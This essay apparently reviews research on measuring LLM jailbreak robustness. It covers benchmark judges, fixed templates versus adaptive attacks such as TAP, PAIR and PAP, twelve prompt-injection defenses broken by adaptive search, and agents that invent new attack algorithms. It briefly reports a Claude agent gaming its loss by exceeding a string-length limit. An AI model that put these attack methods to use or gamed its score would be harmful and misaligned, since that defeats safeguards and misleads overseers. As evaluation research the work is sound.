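Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons for the negative gaps and say that their results cannot distinguish between them. The models may be robust. They may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of what it asks for. They may misunderstand the altered request and give a harmless answer by accident. Or the judge may be wrong, for instance because it cannot decode a harmful answer written in disguised text.

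Failure to understand the requests seems the least likely general explanation. Smaller models should have more trouble with encoded or convoluted requests, yet their gaps were large and positive. Struppek and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Poor understanding could still explain the results of particular attacks. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems, and found that jailbreaking the models reduced accuracy by as much as 92%.

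A more worrying possibility is that the model recognizes a jailbreak's form, which can inflate its robustness score on known attacks without making it any better at identifying harm. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests, 2% of requests in familiar wrappers and 35% of requests in a wrapper it has never seen. On a benchmark of familiar attacks, its robustness is 98% and its gap is −9 points (2% minus 11%). Against the new wrapper, its robustness is 65%, so the benchmark score overstates its robustness to that attack by 33 points.

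A developer can produce this behavior unintentionally. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that, in the data used to train defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), certain trigger phrases appear far more often in attacks than in harmless text. A model trained on such data can learn to react to the phrase instead of the threat. A model could easily learn to react to jailbreak templates in the same way.

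Refusing prompts because of their form still has some value, since many attackers paste in a template they found online. Maple and colleagues expect developers to use such refusals more and think they may do little harm to legitimate users. That seems plausible for text in a strange encoding, but less so for role play, which many people use for harmless purposes.

### Harmless requests in the same wrappers

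The most direct way to test whether a model refuses attacks because of their form is to put harmless requests in the same wrappers. If it does, it will refuse these requests too. Otherwise, it should answer most of them.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, did this with four small open models. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and sent each in three forms: plain, inside an attack template, and inside the template with letters replaced by look-alike characters. These are the percentages that each model refused:

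| Model | Plain (harmful / harmless) | In the template (harmful / harmless) | In the template and encoded (harmful / harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first under the encoded attack, with 98% refused. But Llama also refused 99% of the harmless requests, so it was no longer distinguishing between the two. The template caused most of this increase, raising refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83% without any encoding. The template barely affected Qwen, which still answered two thirds of the harmless requests when they were encoded.

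Mistral's results show how a large negative gap can arise. The model refused 37% of plain harmful requests and 91% of encoded ones. If every answer it gave were unsafe, its Resilience Gap would be −54 points. Encoding raised its refusals of harmless requests even more, from 1% to 64%, so much of the apparent gain must come from the form of the message.

Refusing harmless requests does not by itself prove that a model recognized an attack. In a further test with a different alphabet, Mistral refused 100% of both kinds of request because it could not read either. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether each model could decode the text. Their four models are small and old, and the comparison of all four used only one encoding, so the figures are weak evidence about Gemma 4 31B or Kimi K2.6.

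Developers can sometimes train a detector to stop flagging harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a harm detector that fired on 78% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in such a template. After training on wrapped harmless examples, it fired on none of them. It caught every wrapped harmful prompt both before and after training, so the attack success rate did not change, and a benchmark with only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

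MLCommons could apply the same test to its three unexplained models, but it would need a harmless counterpart for each of the 264 requests. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote such pairs by hand in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, keeping the topic, grammatical form and type of output the same and changing only the goal. They also added and removed the persona, the scenario and the closing instructions separately. Doing the same with MLCommons' prompts would show which part of a wrapper sets off a refusal.

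If Gemma 4 31B answered plain harmless requests but refused wrapped harmless requests about as often as wrapped harmful ones, the wrapper would probably explain its negative gap. If it answered the wrapped harmless requests sensibly and refused only the harmful ones, that would be good evidence of real resistance to those attacks.

Similar checks are already in use. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained earlier Gemma models on jailbroken requests and checked for excess refusals using harmless prompts in adversarial form. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Maple and colleagues say they may test for refusals triggered by a prompt's form in future work.

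### A judge that flags safe answers

MLCommons' judge is a group of language models that rates each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives real help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that goes along with a request but contains nothing useful can therefore count as a successful attack, whereas StrongREJECT would give it a zero.

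The team compared the judge with human labels for 859 answers. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues tuned the judge to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. The human labels are not perfect either. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers and agreed well on whether they were unsafe, but a single person labeled each of the rest.

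False alarms deflate measured robustness. If *u* is the true share of unsafe answers, then

measured unsafe rate = *u* × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − *u*) × false-alarm rate

If 10% of a model's answers under attack are unsafe, its true robustness is 90%. With MLCommons' error rates, the judge would correctly flag 8.4% of all answers as unsafe and wrongly flag another 34.1%. Measured robustness would be 57.5%, which is 32.5 points too low.

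But these error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout, perfectly safe models would appear unsafe 37.9% of the time, about twice the 18.65% that MLCommons measured. The real false-alarm rate was probably below 19% under attack and below 11% for plain requests. The labeled sample came from only 15 requests and ten attacks, and it may have contained a smaller share of clear refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. A lower false-alarm rate would still affect scores. At 10%, with the same miss rate, the model in the example would score 82.6%.

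How judge errors affect the Resilience Gap depends on whether the judge has the same error rates with and without an attack. If it does, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With the published rates, that factor is 1 − 0.164 − 0.379, or about 0.46, so the measured gap would be less than half its true size.

The judge is unlikely to have the same error rate with and without an attack, because answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time in both cases, and the judge catches them all. If the judge also wrongly flags 6% of safe answers to plain requests and 14% of safe answers under attack, the measured unsafe rates are 10.7% and 18.3%. The gap is 7.6 points, almost exactly what MLCommons found, even though the attacks did not change how often the model gave unsafe answers.

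This is only an illustration, and FAR.AI's results show that public attacks can work on these models. But false alarms could also help explain why the unsafe-answer rates for the eleven hazards converge under attack, all falling between 14.8% and 22.7%.

The judge's errors could also produce a negative gap. MLCommons used the same judge to select the 264 requests, and a request qualified if the judge flagged the answers that two of 12 models gave to its plain version. Some requests may have qualified on false alarms alone. If the judge repeated those mistakes in the main test, the unsafe rate for plain requests would be too high. An attack that changed the style of the answers could then lower the measured rate by removing the false alarms.

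MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which cancels errors that affect all models equally but does not correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer. Adding harmless requests would not avoid these mistakes unless the tester counted refusals instead of unsafe answers. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their yes-or-no jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain harmless prompts.

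### What MLCommons keeps secret

MLCommons publishes the attack categories, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates, and a grade and Resilience Gap for each model. It withholds the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It also withholds each model's results by hazard and by attack category. It withholds the hazard results partly because they are sensitive and the team cannot yet calculate reliable margins of error.

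Maple and colleagues have two main reasons for withholding the attacks. Publishing working prompts would help people misuse models that nobody can centrally patch, and developers could train on those exact prompts and get a better score without making their models more robust. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. (Other benchmarks regenerate their prompts instead.)

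Keeping the attacks secret only partly protects the benchmark. They came from public sources, so developers may already have trained against them without knowing they were in the test. The taxonomy is on GitHub, and the 264 plain requests come from a public set. MLCommons can prevent developers from tuning a model to its exact prompts, but not to the well-known attack families those prompts belong to.

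Because the attacks are withheld, outsiders cannot reproduce the results. They can't check whether the team implemented an attack correctly, and the GTA example in Jailbreak Foundry shows that a few missing details can make a model look far more robust than it is. Maple and colleagues say they could not match the published success rates of some attacks, and suggest that different definitions of success and newer models may be why. Without the attacks' names and dates, outsiders also can't work out how many of the eleven were already patched on a given model.

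Outsiders also can't put harmless requests into the same wrappers or rescore the answers with a stricter judge. MLCommons keeps full records and offers controlled access to authorized auditors and researchers. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack code. A member's review is useful, but it is weaker evidence than an independent repeat of the test.

### The fall from 19.8 points

In version 0.5 of the benchmark, from October 2025, text models had a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Both versions used widely known public attacks, but Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models have become much better at resisting them, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

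Negative gaps are also new. MLCommons said of version 0.5 that none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on plain requests. The change could reflect progress, training against familiar wrappers, or a different judge. Comparing the same model in both versions would help narrow this down, but MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists its results without naming the models.

The choice of models alone may explain the fall. The five larger models in version 1.0 bring the average down to 7.57 points. If MLCommons had tested only the three smaller ones, the headline figure would have risen slightly, from 19.8 points to about 21.

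## Fixed templates against adaptive attackers: tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

MLCommons' single-message attacks don't cover an attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, tested both kinds of attack using the same 7,826 harmful requests. The targets were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 added later. Well-known templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but adaptive procedures from 2023 still worked on several percent of requests.

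### Four published attacks and five judges

The requests cover 55 topics, from hate speech to malware, with between 28 and 599 requests on each. Franco attacked them with four published methods:

- h4rm3l (August 2024) is a collection of fixed disguises. Franco used six of them, including Base64 encoding, a cipher, a role play in the style of DAN and the frame of a Wikipedia article.
- PAP (January 2024) has a language model rewrite the request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. It never sees the target's replies.
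- PAIR (October 2023) had up to 12 rounds of revision in each of eight parallel conversations.
- TAP (December 2023), which branches into several lines of revision, had three steps.

The attacking model was an open-weight Qwen model modified so that it would not refuse.

During each attack, a fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes. Five models from five companies then judged the flagged answers, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. The panel could reject false positives but never saw successes the scorer had missed, so the published rates are probably somewhat low.

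The success rates depend heavily on the panel of judges. In the June version of the study, two of three judges had to agree, and TAP's success rate was 11.51% on Opus 4.8 and 6.10% on Fable 5. With the five judges, the same number of searches gives 8.52% and 5.02%. One of the June judges had confirmed at least 99% of the flagged answers, so in practice only one of the other two needed to agree. The new judges also differ widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5% of flagged answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. If all five had to agree, the combined rate for TAP and PAP on Opus 4.8 would fall from 5.76% to 1.37%, and if one were enough, it would rise to 10.39%. Attacks succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 under every rule, so that comparison is much more reliable than the percentages themselves.

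According to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), the Institute published the study on June 15, so the Fable 5 answers also predate the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report.

### Old templates and old procedures

| Attack | First published | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | October 2023 | 7.66% (333 of 4,346) | 4.70% (177 of 3,766) |
| TAP | December 2023 | 8.52% (667 of 7,826) | 5.02% (393 of 7,826) |
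| PAP | January 2024 | 3.00% (235 of 7,826) | 0.42% (33 of 7,826) |
| Fixed templates (h4rm3l) | August 2024 | 0.17% (80 of 46,956) | 0.04% (17 of 46,956) |

(PAIR covered 38 of the 55 topics on Opus 4.8 and only 27 on Fable 5, where a bug stopped the run, so its two rates are not directly comparable.)

Age alone can't explain why the templates failed, because TAP and PAIR are older than the h4rm3l paper, though some of its disguises, such as the DAN role play from December 2022, are older still. With TAP and PAIR, the attacking model writes the text during the test, and Franco used a model released well after both procedures were published. Such a procedure therefore gets stronger whenever a better attacking model appears, while a template keeps wording that developers have had years to train against.

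The comparison is not quite fair to the templates, because a template attempt is one prompt, while a TAP attempt is a search that can send the target up to 24 prompts per request (3, then 9, then 12). If 24 template prompts succeeded independently at the measured rates, at least one would work on about 4.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.9% of requests to Fable 5. Extra tries could therefore account for nearly half of TAP's success on Opus 4.8, but much less of its success on Fable 5. This estimate is generous to the templates, because resending the same text to a model that has just refused it is unlikely to be an independent try.

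PAP is a cleaner comparison because it also gets only one prompt. It succeeded about 18 times as often as the templates on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5. PAP is still a fixed attack, because it finishes its text before the target answers, but it writes a new text for each request. Much of the templates' weakness must therefore come from their familiar wording rather than their failure to adapt.

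Many of TAP's successes didn't need feedback from the target either. By the June panel's count, 247 of TAP's 477 successes on Fable 5 came at the first step. In the standard version of TAP, the attacking model hasn't yet seen a reply from the target at that step.

These results cover six well-known templates, and Franco reports no test of several combined, which is how AutoRedTeamer got its best results. Templates can still work very well on other models, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

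### How blocked templates dilute a score

Blocked attacks raise a model's average robustness score, and Franco's counts make it possible to calculate by how much:

| Attack pool | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, TAP and PAP | 1,235 of 19,998 (6.2%) | 603 of 19,418 (3.1%) |
| Fixed templates only | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |
| All four | 1,315 of 66,954 (2.0%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.9%) |

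Adding the templates to the pool cuts the attack success rate by more than two thirds on both models, even though the models themselves are unchanged. Measured robustness rises from 93.8% to 98.0% on Opus 4.8 and from 96.9% to 99.1% on Fable 5.

The effect is so large because each request meets six templates but only one TAP search. If *w* is the templates' share of all attempts, then

pooled success rate = *w* × (templates' rate) + (1 − *w*) × (other attacks' rate)

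On Opus 4.8, *w* is 0.70, so the pooled rate is 0.70 × 0.17% + 0.30 × 6.2%, or about 2.0%. If there were twelve templates instead of six, with the same success rate, the pooled rate would be 1.2%.

Counting the same answers in other ways gives quite different results. If each of the four methods counts equally, the success rate on Opus 4.8 is 4.8%. The share of requests that at least one attack got answered is between 8.5% and 16.8%. The lower figure is the rate for TAP alone, and the upper figure assumes that no two attacks succeeded on the same request.

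In the study's June version, the many template attempts diluted the rates for individual topics, as Franco noted at the time. That version charted robustness by category over all attempts, and Opus 4.8 scored about 96% on child safety. On the TAP and PAP attempts alone, judged by the same panel, it scored about 84% in that category. The revised study compares categories using only TAP and PAP.

### Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5

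Franco ran TAP and PAP on Fable 5.1 some months later, with the same requests and judges:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

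Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall. Most of the change from Fable 5 came from PAP, a single persuasive rewrite, which worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic requests, PAP's success rate rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Fable 5.1 did improve in some areas, such as child safety, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

A different attacking model may account for some of the decline. Franco replaced the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker with a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, and better-written attacks can raise the success rate even when the target hasn't changed. Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't explain the whole decline. The two attackers are similar in size and origin. The child-safety attacks became less successful, which a stronger attacker should not cause. A stronger attacker should also have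 helped TAP and PAP about equally, but the gap between the two Fable models is far larger for PAP.

The argument that a better attacker would help PAP and TAP equally is weak. It could easily help PAP more, because PAP gets one chance and depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while TAP can make up for a poor first prompt with later ones. Franco adds that the gap for TAP is exactly zero among answered attempts, but the study reports 9.74% and 12.07%. The child-safety result is better evidence, but only that Fable 5.1 improved in that category. Rerunning PAP on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would take 7,826 requests and answer most of the question. Franco acknowledges that this test is missing and treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size.

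Fable 5 returned no text in 43.9% of the attempts, and an empty answer cannot count as a successful attack. Among answered attempts, TAP's success rates on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are nearly the same. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes mostly from empty answers, and that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

This conclusion may be too strong. Each model answered a different set of attempts, so the last two rows of the table are no longer directly comparable. An empty reply is a failure for the attacker, whatever caused it. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block more borderline requests than earlier models' classifiers did, which may explain many of the empty replies. But if some came from technical faults in the service that connected Franco to the model, Fable 5's measured robustness is too high.

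A developer's own release tests can miss a decline of this kind if they use other attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1's sister model, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent models. Mythos 5.1 also had the company's best result so far on an outside benchmark of resistance to hidden instructions. Both results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot resists persuasively rewritten requests.

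Franco's results are a good reason to rerun known attacks on every release, even if the attacking model explains part of the decline. A company that relied on Fable 5's 0.42% when it upgraded would have missed the change. PAP is also an old, public method that takes few resources to run.

Franco did not test Fable 5.1 with the templates that no longer work, so we don't know whether that model still blocks them. A tester who deletes every blocked template would not notice if an update let one through again. It is better to keep the blocked templates and report their results separately from those of templates that still work, so that they can reveal a regression without lowering the main score. When the attacking model changes, the tester should also rerun the previous version of the target with the new attacker.

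### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Franco's TAP attack used a modest number of prompts and was not designed around Anthropic's defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested attacks that had large budgets and were designed around each defense. It covered twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

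The researchers tested only two of the twelve defenses against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples. They attacked both using reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model learns from a score for each attempt. The attacking model was given the methods section of the paper describing the defense and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per request. It succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

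The other ten defenses target prompt injection (hidden instructions). For most of these, the team used a search in which a language model repeatedly altered the most promising attacks, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fixed attack for comparison was a single template from AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents. These are the attack success rates on two of the models, in percent:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro (fixed / adaptive) | GPT-5 Mini (fixed / adaptive) |
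|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 0 / 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 / 99 | 0 / 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 / 95 | 0 / 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 0 / 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 0 / 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 0 / 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 0 / 56 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to make the user's real task clearer. The next four are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions.

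On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both had a measured robustness of 100% against the fixed template. When the attacker adapted, PIGuard's robustness fell to 29% and MELON's to 11%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show the limits of fixed tests most clearly. The template never worked, with or without a defense, so it could not show whether any of the seven defenses helped. The adaptive search found large differences between them. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, while PromptGuard did not change it. The search didn't need a huge number of attempts either. When it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense.

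People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and for each of the 29 scenarios that the search also tried, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors people because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but counts only one run of the search. The best single participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

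The fixed test used one template, while the search could make up to 800 attempts and adapt after each reply. The gap between their results reflects both advantages.

### How much comes from simply trying again

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) separated these two advantages in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 HarmBench requests. The fixed test sent one set prompt for each request. The adaptive attacker, another small model, had ten attempts per request and saw the target's replies.

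Without a defense, the success rate on Qwen rose from 34.0% in the fixed test to 74.3% in the adaptive one. The strongest defense hardened the prompt and had the model check its own answer before releasing it. The success rate against that defense rose from 9.7% to 45.0%.

The researchers then hid the replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. On a sample of 100 requests to the undefended model, this blind attacker succeeded on 70, the attacker that could read the replies on 72, and the fixed test on 33. With the strongest defense, the numbers were 41, 48 and 11. On Qwen, most of the advantage over the fixed test therefore came from writing more new prompts, and reading the replies added little. This fits TAP's many early successes on Fable 5, though a small attacking model may be bad at using the replies, and a stronger one might gain more from them.

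Fixed tests can also fail to show which defense is better. On Llama, Spotlighting allowed 7.0% of fixed attacks and a simple safety reminder allowed 8.0%, too small a difference to matter. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded 31.3% of the time against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder.

Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and sent each one once to Llama behind the same defense, and only 7% worked. The prompts an adaptive attacker finds may be of little use against another model, even when the method that produced them works on both. A tool that stores only successful prompts would not capture that method.

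### Why TAP scored zero on GPT-5.1

TAP's success on Anthropic's models seems to conflict with the results in Jailbreak Foundry, where TAP never worked on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may resist TAP better than Anthropic's models do. The two tests also used different attackers, budgets, code, judges and requests, and some of these differences could explain the results.

The attacking model is a strong candidate for explaining the difference in results. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the default settings from its original paper, and the TAP paper dates from 2023. If those settings included an attacker from that period, it may have been too weak to fool a model from late 2025, or it may have refused to write some of the prompts. Franco avoided both problems by using a newer model with its refusals removed.

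A small budget is a less likely cause, because Franco's searches were only three steps deep and many of their successes came at the first step. Faulty code cannot be the whole explanation, because the same program worked well on GPT-4o, though its success rate was eight points lower than in the original paper.

The final judges don't explain the conflict, because Franco reported the higher success rate under the stricter rule. Franco counted an attack as successful only if four of five judges agreed, while Jailbreak Foundry relied on GPT-4o alone. The scorer used during the search could still have made a difference, since TAP uses its scores to decide which lines of attack to continue, and a poor scorer can make it drop promising ones.

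The choice of requests may matter as much as any of these factors. Jailbreak Foundry used AdvBench, a set of requests that models refuse very reliably. When Bayoumi and colleagues sent AdvBench prompts to their small, undefended models, only 0.7% succeeded, so they switched to HarmBench. Franco's collection is broader and includes topics such as insults and market manipulation. On Fable 5, TAP succeeded on 8.2% of ethical and social requests but only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests.

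The gap between zero and Fable 5's 5% may also be smaller than it looks. Jailbreak Foundry's results include rates such as 78%, 90% and 94%, which are consistent with a sample of 50 requests. If TAP worked on 5% of requests to GPT-5.1, a test with 50 requests would record zero successes about 8% of the time. Running Franco's attacker on GPT-5.1 with the same 7,826 requests and judges would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

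## Claudini and AutoRISE: from published attacks to new ones

Franco and Jailbreak Foundry reran published attacks more or less as described. Other researchers give an agent published attacks and ask it to write better ones. The new attacks often outperform the ones the agent started from, but mostly by combining and tuning known ideas.

### WildTeaming: tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early system of this kind, which broke jailbreaks into tactics. The researchers took 16,854 adversarial prompts from two large public logs of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to attack anything. They gave GPT-4 a starting list of 35 tactics and had it search the prompts for these and others. It found about 105,000 uses of a tactic, such as adding a disclaimer or making the request sound like a joke, which the team grouped into about 5,700 clusters. To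 attack a model, the system picked several tactics, had a language model rewrite a harmful request with them, and discarded drafts that were off topic or no longer harmful.

WildTeaming's main claim is that it finds up to 4.6 times more "diverse and successful" attacks than earlier methods. That figure counts different ways of getting an answer, and WildTeaming did not get many more requests answered. On GPT-4 it succeeded on 79.9% of requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. When each method had 30 tries to find up to five clearly different attacks for the same request, WildTeaming scored 1.1 to 1.5 times as high as PAIR, depending on the model. The ratio reaches about 4.5 only against AutoDAN, an older method that almost always found exactly one attack per request.

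Two attacks counted as different if their texts differed enough, so two wordings of the same trick could count as different attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that recombining tactics produces variety, but weaker evidence that it exposes new weaknesses.

### Claudini: agents that rewrite attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that improve whole attack algorithms. These algorithms use a model's internal numbers to search for a string of characters, often gibberish, that pushes the model into a chosen output. GCG, from 2023, is the standard method. The agent writes the search algorithm, which then finds the strings.

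Each agent starts with the code and scores of 33 methods published between 2019 and 2026. It then works in a loop:

1. It reads the existing methods and their results.
2. It proposes a new method and writes the code.
3. It runs the method on a fixed compute budget.
4. It uses the result to decide what to change next, and the new method joins the library.

The score is a loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the text the attacker wants. Lower is better.

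The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method fooled the safeguard on 19 of the 40 (47.5%). Claude's best methods from two separate runs fooled it on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%). An attacker who got past the safeguard would still have to get an answer from the chatbot behind it.

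Some of that gap may come from tuning. The results for this target include no tuned versions of the older methods, and the researchers had removed the jailbreak-specific parts of several methods. They warn that comparisons with untuned attacks can make a new method look more original than it is.

In a second experiment with a tougher comparison, the agents developed algorithms for forcing three small models to output random text, while a standard tuning program adjusted the settings of 25 of the older methods over 100 rounds each. The team then tested the best methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that was trained to resist prompt injection and was not used in the search. On 50 test instructions, the best methods from Claude and from Kimi K2.6 made it output the attacker's chosen word every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best tuned older method.

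The algorithm transferred to Meta-SecAlign, but it computed a new string for each attack using that model's internals, so no string had to transfer. Attackers don't have that access to closed models like GPT-5.1, so the 100% success rate is little evidence of how well the algorithm would work on them.

The improvement also varied by model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude's best method on the random-text task had a loss of 0.27 on new texts, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned older method. On Llama 2 7B, another model used in the search, the same method had a loss of 4.49, no better than plain GCG's 4.15.

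### How new the algorithms were

*Claudini* calls its algorithms novel in the abstract but reports no "fundamental algorithmic novelty" in the discussion. The team traced each method's history and found that most progress came from merging published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude's best method on the random-text task merged pieces of existing attacks, and the agent then tried 46 versions that differed only in their settings. Most of the new ideas were ways to get a stalled search moving again. One of these, iterated local search, was already known in general optimization, and the paper cites a 2003 handbook chapter on it.

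The team also tested how much the agents depended on the library by giving them only GCG. These are the lowest losses each agent reached on the development texts:

| Agent | GCG only | All 33 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

A simple program that automatically tuned the older methods had reached 1.41. Claude did worse than that without the library and far better with it.

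Even this test did not completely remove earlier work, because the agents kept their internet access. Claude found another published method online and used it, and might have done even worse without internet access. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed a Claude run on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions, so the team rewound the GPT-5.5 run to before that point.

An agent that sees its own score can also learn to cheat. Late in one run against the safeguard, Claude lengthened its strings beyond the limit and started new searches from its best earlier string. These changes sharply reduced the loss on the development request but did not help on the held-out requests.

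### AutoRISE: editing the attack program

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, applied a similar loop to jailbreaks in ordinary language, which need no access to a model's internals. A coding agent edits a single program that starts with nine known techniques, including role play, encoding and planted examples. After each edit, the program attacks its targets for five minutes. The edit stays if the score rises, and otherwise the agent undoes it. The score is

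score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered)

An attack succeeds if at least two of three judges agree. "Novelty" is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the last three rounds. A prompt that uses a technique from 2023 can therefore count as novel, and so can a prompt the agent last used four rounds ago.

The researchers ran the system twice, for about $116 in total. The Standard run attacked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the Frontier run attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They kept 200 successful prompts from each run and compared them with eight existing collections. The strongest was JBDistill-Bench, a selection of prompts from existing attacks. These are the attack success rates on the five models that neither run had attacked, in percent:

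| Model | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0 | 88.0 | 43.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6 | 65.0 | 41.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Mean | 23.0 | 40.0 | 35.7 |

The headline gain of 17 points is the difference between 40.0 and 23.0. It halves to 8.5 points without GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model that the Standard run had attacked. The Frontier prompts do better, leading by about 14 points on the other four models. A second claim, of gains up to 16 points on frontier models, refers to GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which the Frontier run had already attacked.

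Some of the other comparisons are too easy. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT supply harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any working jailbreak should succeed more often. AutoRISE's prompts had all succeeded in earlier trials, but one success did not make a prompt a dependable test. When Gautam and colleagues sent the successful prompts to the same model again, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

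In the Standard run, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successes. In the Frontier run, the starting techniques stalled at 1% to 2%, and the agent added two more, which produced 97% of the successes. One hides the request in a cipher, and the other puts many harmless examples before it. The researchers call both "structural inventions".

AutoRISE's two additions were new to the program, but researchers had described close matches for both in 2024, under the names bijection learning and many-shot jailbreaking. Encoding and planted examples were also already among the nine starting techniques, and the agent's instructions suggested trying both. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) takes some of its encoding attacks from papers published in 2023 and 2024. The agent may have remembered the two additions from its training data or worked them out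 itself, and the results don't show which.

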